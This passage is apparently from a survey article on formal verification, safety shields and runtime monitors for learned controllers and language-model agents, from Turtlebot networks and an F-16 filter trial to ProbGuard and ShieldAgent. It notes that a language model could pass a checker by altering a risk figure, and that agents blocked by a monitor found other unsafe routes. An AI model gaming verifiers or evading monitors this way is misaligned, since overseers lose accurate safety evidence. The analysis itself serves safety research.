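| Train on varied tracks, precise sensor | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
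| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensor | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

The difference is clearest in the bridge task. The robot never crosses with a fixed shield because it cannot work out where the bridge is, but with an adaptive shield it learns to walk to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank.

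The shield added at most 15% to the computing time, but designing it takes expert work. The case studies required 32 separate proofs. KeYmaera X found 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, and the other five would take an experienced user up to an hour each. The designer also has to know the distribution of the sensor noise and, for the varied tracks, a limit on how quickly the slope can change.

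### Rejecting trained policies

Verification can also help an engineer choose among trained policies. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, trained 780 networks to steer a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, to a target without a map. Each network has only nine inputs, which are distance readings from seven laser beams and the direction and distance of the target. It has two hidden layers of 16 units and chooses between moving forward, turning left and turning right. All 780 networks had succeeded in at least 96% of their attempts during training.

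The researchers used Marabou to check six properties of each network. For three of them, they checked whether the network ever moves the robot forward into an obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right when it could turn away. The other three concern endless turning on the spot. For example, a robot that turns right and then left is back where it started, and a network that always gives the same output for the same input will repeat the two turns forever.

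Checking for a loop requires several copies of the network and a rule for how the readings change between them. The beams are 30 degrees apart and each turn is 30 degrees, so a turn shifts six of the seven readings by one place and adds a new reading, and a full circle takes 12 copies. Loop queries usually ran for hours, while collision queries took seconds. Of all queries, 9.6% reached the 12-hour limit.

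The Marabou verifier found a collision defect in 752 of the 780 networks. Only two networks, both trained with PPO, passed all six checks. A gradient-based search for bad inputs found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations, so a third would have gone unnoticed without a complete verifier. Further training sometimes introduced a circling defect into networks that had been free of it, in 21 cases for DDQN and one for PPO.

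These counts are not failure rates, because the verifier accepts any combination of readings that fits the property, including some that a robot may hardly ever meet. A network can therefore succeed in 96% of its attempts and still have a defect. Passing the checks is also limited evidence, because they cover single steps and turning on the spot, not whole journeys. Amir and colleagues confirmed on a physical Turtlebot that rejected networks misbehaved, but they don't give the number of physical runs.

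### Filters on drones, spacecraft and aircraft

A human pilot flew the aircraft in the best-documented recent flight trial of a safety filter, and the most detailed tests of a proved filter on a learned controller took place in simulation.

In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) trained a network to fly a simulated drone through mazes by imitating a planner that had access to the map. The planner covers the route with overlapping cells, each an ellipsoid of permitted positions and velocities. At each time step, the accelerations that keep the drone in its current cell form an ellipse. If the network proposes an acceleration outside this ellipse, the safety layer starts from the centre and takes ten small steps toward the permitted acceleration closest to the proposed one. They prove that every step stays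 inside the ellipse, so the result is safe even though it only approximates the closest permitted acceleration.

Before training, every unfiltered flight hit a wall. The filter prevented all contact, but no drone reached its goal. In a later test on 72 mazes, a trained policy hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights. Adding the filter prevented all 18 collisions, but fewer flights reached the goal, because a drone can stop while its policy keeps proposing the same blocked move. Even after training on the full data set, the filter corrected about two fifths of the proposals, many of which would not have led to a collision. The guarantee covers only motion without wind, and in gusts some drones left their cells even though every acceleration had passed the filter.

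*Aero-VPA* (2026) reports how often a shield intervened on learned drone policies in a benchmark of 180 missions per policy. On one type of mission, one policy succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts without the shield and in 19 of 36 with it. Averaged over all of that policy's missions, the shield made the drone back off 0.87 times and nudged it aside 2.05 times per mission, and its barrier rule was active for 12.9 seconds per mission. The shield was useful in these tests, but a safety guarantee would also require a proof of its rules.

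*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a filter placed after spacecraft neural controllers trained with reinforcement learning. Like a shield, the filter corrects unsafe commands or switches to a verified backup controller. The paper covers the design but does not report hours flown, interventions or failures.

The aircraft trial is Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. In September 2024, the team tested a filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet. The filter continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level 180-degree turn, and computes the smallest safety margin h along the way. The aircraft then follows a mixture of two commands,

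(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh),

where β sets how abruptly the filter takes over. Far from any limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies freely. When the margin reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. A theorem shows that this mixture keeps the aircraft safe in the model, whoever or whatever gives the first command, provided that the command varies smoothly enough with the aircraft's state.

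The pilot tried to break through a floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet and the edge of a permitted zone, and the filter prevented it each time. The aircraft did exceed its g-force limit by fractions of a g. In the model, the controls respond with a simple lag, while the real ones respond in a more complicated way and overshoot. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin or using a better model of the controls.

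They report success on all 14 test points over five flights, but do not report the total time under the filter or the number of interventions. Even if the 14 tests were a random sample, the failure rate could be as high as 23% at 95% confidence. The theorem would also apply to a neural network whose commands vary smoothly enough, but these flights did not test one.

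## Proposals for open-ended agents and language models

The train, the drones and the fighter jet each had one task that an engineer could describe in advance. An agent built on a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) is given tasks in ordinary language, such as booking a flight, repairing a program or running a warehouse. Nobody has a list of the states it might encounter or a formula for everything it should avoid. Work on such agents therefore consists mainly of proposals, with a few small experiments.

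### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one that has a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states the property the system should have, and a verifier provides assurance that the system has this property in the world model. The delivery robot already fits this definition, with its MDP as the world model, P≤0.03 [F crash] as the specification and a model checker as the verifier. The paper proposes the same approach for far more capable systems.

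The definition allows a set of world models or a probability distribution over them. If one model gives a fast step in the robot's doorway a 2% chance of causing a crash and another gives it 4%, a guarantee over the set has to use 4%. An engineer who gives the first model a weight of 90% and the second 10% gets an average risk of 2.2%, which is within the robot's threshold but is reliable only if the weights are.

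Dalrymple and colleagues also ask that the world model include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, be conservative. The shield for the hot-water tank used such a model, which included every flow rate the pipes allow.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has backed this idea with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI can do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verified "gatekeeper".

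Both plans have changed. In an interview published in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025), the programme explained that shortly before applications closed, it had cancelled a competition for a machine-learning team because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the needed capabilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Ammann, who has since succeeded David Dalrymple as director, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

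ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, which test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct. Earlier projects on physical systems continue to their scheduled end. In one of them, researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of how it operates.

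This shift makes the programme a weaker test of the original proposal. Source code already specifies fairly exactly what a program will do, but a supply chain or a hospital has no equivalent. Success in cybersecurity would therefore be good evidence about the verifier but much weaker evidence about world models.

### Delgrange's loop

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, addresses the missing world model directly. The agent would learn a model that a verifier can analyse, and keep checking it while it learns. The proposal has four components: rewards derived from a formal specification, verification during training, a running estimate of the world model's error, and a loop in which a language model writes new world models when the agent meets something unfamiliar. The loop has five steps:

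1. The language model proposes a specification or splits the task into subtasks, using human instructions or the agent's first observations.
2. It writes a program in a formal language such as PRISM's, which serves as the world model.
3. A model checker such as Storm tests the program against the specification and may return a counterexample.
4. The language model revises the program or proposes new subtasks.
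5. The agent carries out a policy for one subtask, collects new experience and returns to the first step.

Delgrange's example is an agent that delivers packages in a warehouse without hitting workers or other robots. When it finds a corridor blocked, part of its specification no longer applies. The language model revises the specification, writes a matching program and submits it to the checker. The resulting world model then guides the agent around the blockage.

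Suppose the new program assigns a shortcut a 3% risk of collision with a forklift, but the requirement allows only 1%. The checker returns a run that ends in a collision. The language model could add a subtask, such as waiting until the crossing is clear, or it could change the 3% to 0.5%. Either change would make the program pass, because the checker compares the program with the specification and has no access to the warehouse. Only the experience collected in the fifth step can expose the wrong number, and collecting it could involve a real collision.

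Delgrange suggests training the language model with the checker's verdicts as a reward. This could make the problem worse by rewarding the language model for leaving out hazards such as forklifts, since a warehouse without them is easier to prove safe.

The third component is the proposed safeguard. In the example, an agent trained mainly in the main corridor discovers a rarely used shortcut. Its world model predicts the route is safe, but the agent has little data about it, so the verifier should mark it as uncertified. Delgrange acknowledges that existing error estimates are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution, which a changing policy violates. Delgrange also warns that generated programs may be inconsistent, repeated checking may be slow, and errors may grow as specifications drift.

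The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. Researchers have tested some components separately, including shields that work during training and latent models with error bounds, but they have not tested the complete loop.

### Language models that write controllers

The closest experiment is in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers supply the world model, and a language model writes the controller. The controller is a list of rules, such as "take any move that gets closer to the goal, doesn't hit a wall and cannot slip into the obstacle's path". PRISM checks the list on a few small training maps, and the language model receives a report on the failures.

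In the main task, an agent visits three goals in order on a slippery grid while an obstacle patrols part of it. One early rule list had only an 18.7% probability of avoiding the obstacle on the way to the first goal, well below the required 70%. The report identified a square where many runs failed and the rule that applied there. That rule allowed only a downward move, which had a 15% chance of ending in a collision. The language model added "not risky" to the rule, which changed the controller's behaviour on every map.

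After this loop, a program tries small edits to the best lists. The table shows the share of new test cases on which PRISM verified the final controllers. The test grids measure up to 20 by 20 squares, compared with at most 11 by 11 in training. The PPO policies used the same hand-written features as the rules.

| Controller | Random grids | Grids with a common layout | Long Pac-Man games |
|---|---|---|---|
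| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91% | 89% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 68% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85% | 94% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, restarts instead of feedback | 77% | 75% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, first answer only | 76% | 43% | 0% |
| PPO | 77% | 60% | 0% |

On the random grids, feedback from the checker raised the share by 14 percentage points compared with asking again without feedback. The Pac-Man result is partly due to a strict requirement: for games of length 50, the permitted risk of being caught was 56%, less than one percentage point above the lowest possible risk.

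Verifying an existing rule list took a median of 2.7 seconds, and generating a new one took about 13 minutes. For the longest Pac-Man games, the full MDP was too large to build, but PRISM could still check the part that the rules allowed, which had 14.1 million states. Gross's studies of trained networks contained no case where the full MDP was too large to build but the part allowed by the policy could still be checked.

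Verifying a controller guarantees only that it meets its stated requirement, which may still allow too much risk. The grid task allows a 30% chance of a collision on the way to each goal, which is far too high for a robot working around people. Arya and colleagues also wrote the vocabulary for the rules by hand and assumed that the models were exact.

### Language models that write world models

Arya and colleagues mention one robotics study in which a language model writes the MDP and a model checker computes the strategy. Most related work uses ordinary program code. In *OPINE-World* (2026), an AI system writes a program that predicts a single next state of an unfamiliar puzzle game, and each wrong prediction becomes a counterexample for the next version. This resembles Delgrange's loop, except that the counterexamples come from the game instead of a model checker. *CASSANDRA* (2026) reports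 that earlier programs for random environments had not been tested in complex ones.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows that a world model written as code can pass its test and still lead a planner to play worse. Language models from the GPT-5 family wrote the rules of board games as code. The test accepted a program if it predicted every move correctly in a sample of randomly played games. In one game, the written rules given to the language model left out a tiebreak, which applies in 2.5% of random games but decides about half of the games between competent players. A program without the tiebreak could still pass the test. A planner whose rules lacked the tiebreak won 40.4% of 4,800 games, compared with 49.5% for a planner with the correct rules.

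If random play triggers a rule with probability r, a sample of N games misses it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. A sample of 30 games misses the tiebreak 47% of the time, and reducing this to 1% takes 182 games. In these experiments, additional examples did not help the language models recover the missing rule, but stating the rule did. Newer models may be better at inferring rules, but games that never trigger a rule provide no evidence of it.

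The warehouse has the same problem. If the test data come mainly from the main corridor, they contain few forklifts, but a planner looking for the fastest route will take the shortcut, which those data barely cover. Aguilar Martín proposes testing the model where the planner will use it. In another game, a faulty program passed all 8,156 checks from random play and then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the fault.

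### Tests on language-model agents

Other researchers leave the agent unchanged and try to check or restrain it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 and finds no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task.

In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) applied the COOL-MC method, which builds and checks a policy's Markov chain, to five small language models. Each model received the states as text. On a slippery 4-by-4 grid with holes, four of the five models had a 96% to 98% probability of falling in, compared with 18% for a deep reinforcement learning policy. The fifth never fell in, but it visited only four squares, too few to reach the goal six moves away in the opposite corner. In a taxi task, three models were certain to run out of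 fuel.

These models were weak even for 2025, so we can infer little about current agents from their failure rates. The method's limits matter more. The largest completed chain had 691 states, and one model that writes out its reasoning took over four hours to cover 17 states. The method also requires the model to give the same answer whenever it receives the same description, with no memory of earlier steps. Most agents remember their conversation, so the state must include it. If each position in a text can hold any of 100,000 words or word fragments, a text with 50 positions has 10²⁵⁰ possible versions.

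*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a small Markov chain from the agent's behaviour, which avoids having to list the agent's inputs. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is one state, and recorded runs provide the transition probabilities. While the agent works, PRISM computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from the current state. If this falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The table shows results for a simulated household agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

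| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting made the agent much safer mostly by preventing it from doing anything, since about 87% of runs were safe but didn't complete the task. Warnings preserved most of the agent's usefulness but left one run in seven unsafe.

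The probabilities have no guarantee either. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs. They calculated that a general guarantee for the household tasks, accurate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. They also tested the monitor on a driving system without a language model. The monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives at a threshold of 30%, but at 50% it raised false alarms on 75% of them.

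*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) checks each action of a web agent against written policies. A language model translates the policy documents into temporal-logic rules, and training gives each rule a weight. The shield then compares the probabilities of two situations, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it does not. Each probability is proportional to e raised to the total weight of the rules satisfied in that situation. Suppose the only relevant rule forbids deleting data without confirmation and has a weight of 2. Without confirmation, deleting satisfies no rule and gets a probability of 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, while not deleting gets 88%. The shield blocks the deletion because its probability is too far below that of not deleting.

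In tests on six web environments, the shield found 90.1% of the violated rules and had a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. These rates measure agreement with the rules, not the chance of harm. If an agent breaks ten rules and the shield's errors are independent, the shield catches all ten about 35% of the time.

Blocking individual unsafe actions may also fail to make the whole task safe. Dantas and colleagues review a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. This result comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their review's nine main findings the lowest certainty rating.

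### Objections and replies

Nobody has an adequate model of people or of the physical world at large. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that a learned model's predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world model does not have to be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and the use.

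That reply works well for narrow requirements. The proof about the train has to assume a limit on the slope of the track, but nothing about the passengers. The reply works less well when people are part of the hazard. A cautious model of the robot's doorway would allow a person to step in front of the robot at any moment, and under that model no policy that sends the robot into the doorway is safe. Ruling out such behaviour makes the robot useful, but the guarantee then depends on an assumption about people that someone has to test.

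Specifications can also fail to cover a harm. For example, a robot that never crashes but leaves its packages in front of a fire exit satisfies P≤0.03 [F crash], which only limits the probability of a crash. Translating requirements into a formal language can add further errors. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A verifier would still accept the incorrect translations if they were grammatical.

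To help people write and audit specifications, Ammann proposes tools that expose edge cases and hidden assumptions, and procedures that let the people affected deliberate over acceptable risks. The thesis also proposes limiting the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. This could cover harms that no one listed, but only if the world model predicts them and someone has defined what counts as harm. The tools are goals of the programme, and the thesis reports no results from them.

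Even with a good specification, a proof about a model may not apply to the real system. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) argues that when a verified program reproduces the declared rules exactly, all remaining error lies in the specification and in perception. There is little scope for such error in a board game, but the declared rules for a warehouse are themselves a guess about how forklifts behave.

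Delgrange responds by measuring the model's error continuously and withholding certification where data are scarce. Ammann proposes backup controllers and monitors that check whether new observations fit the model. Both would help, but a monitor can detect a mismatch only after it has occurred, and some accidents happen too fast for a backup controller to take over. As evidence that proofs can matter in practice, Ammann cites seL4, a verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. This is a strong example for software, but the proof did not require predicting the weather or how people behave.

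### Cheaper proofs

In 2026, AI systems wrote machine-checked proofs of major theorems that had been open for decades. A small, trusted program checks every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. The same approach suits safety certificates, which are hard to find but much easier to check.

Proofs that took less effort would remove some of the obstacles in this field, since effort has long limited proofs about large software systems. Machine checking would also have caught Clark's false theorem about barrier functions before five later works relied on it. An AI might find structure in a controller that removes the need to divide the state space into cells, as one line of algebra did for the walker on an endless staircase. This would not work for every controller, since network verification remains NP-hard in the worst case and an unsafe controller has no safety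 proof.

Mathematicians agree on what a famous conjecture says, often long before anyone can prove it. For a safety proof, an engineer has to write both the requirement and the model, and a flawless proof does not correct a mistake in either. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and wants people to concentrate their checking there.

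AI can also draft models and specifications faster and search them for contradictions. Testing them against the world is still slow when it depends on physical events. For example, thousands of test deliveries take weeks of driving even if an AI writes the proof quickly.
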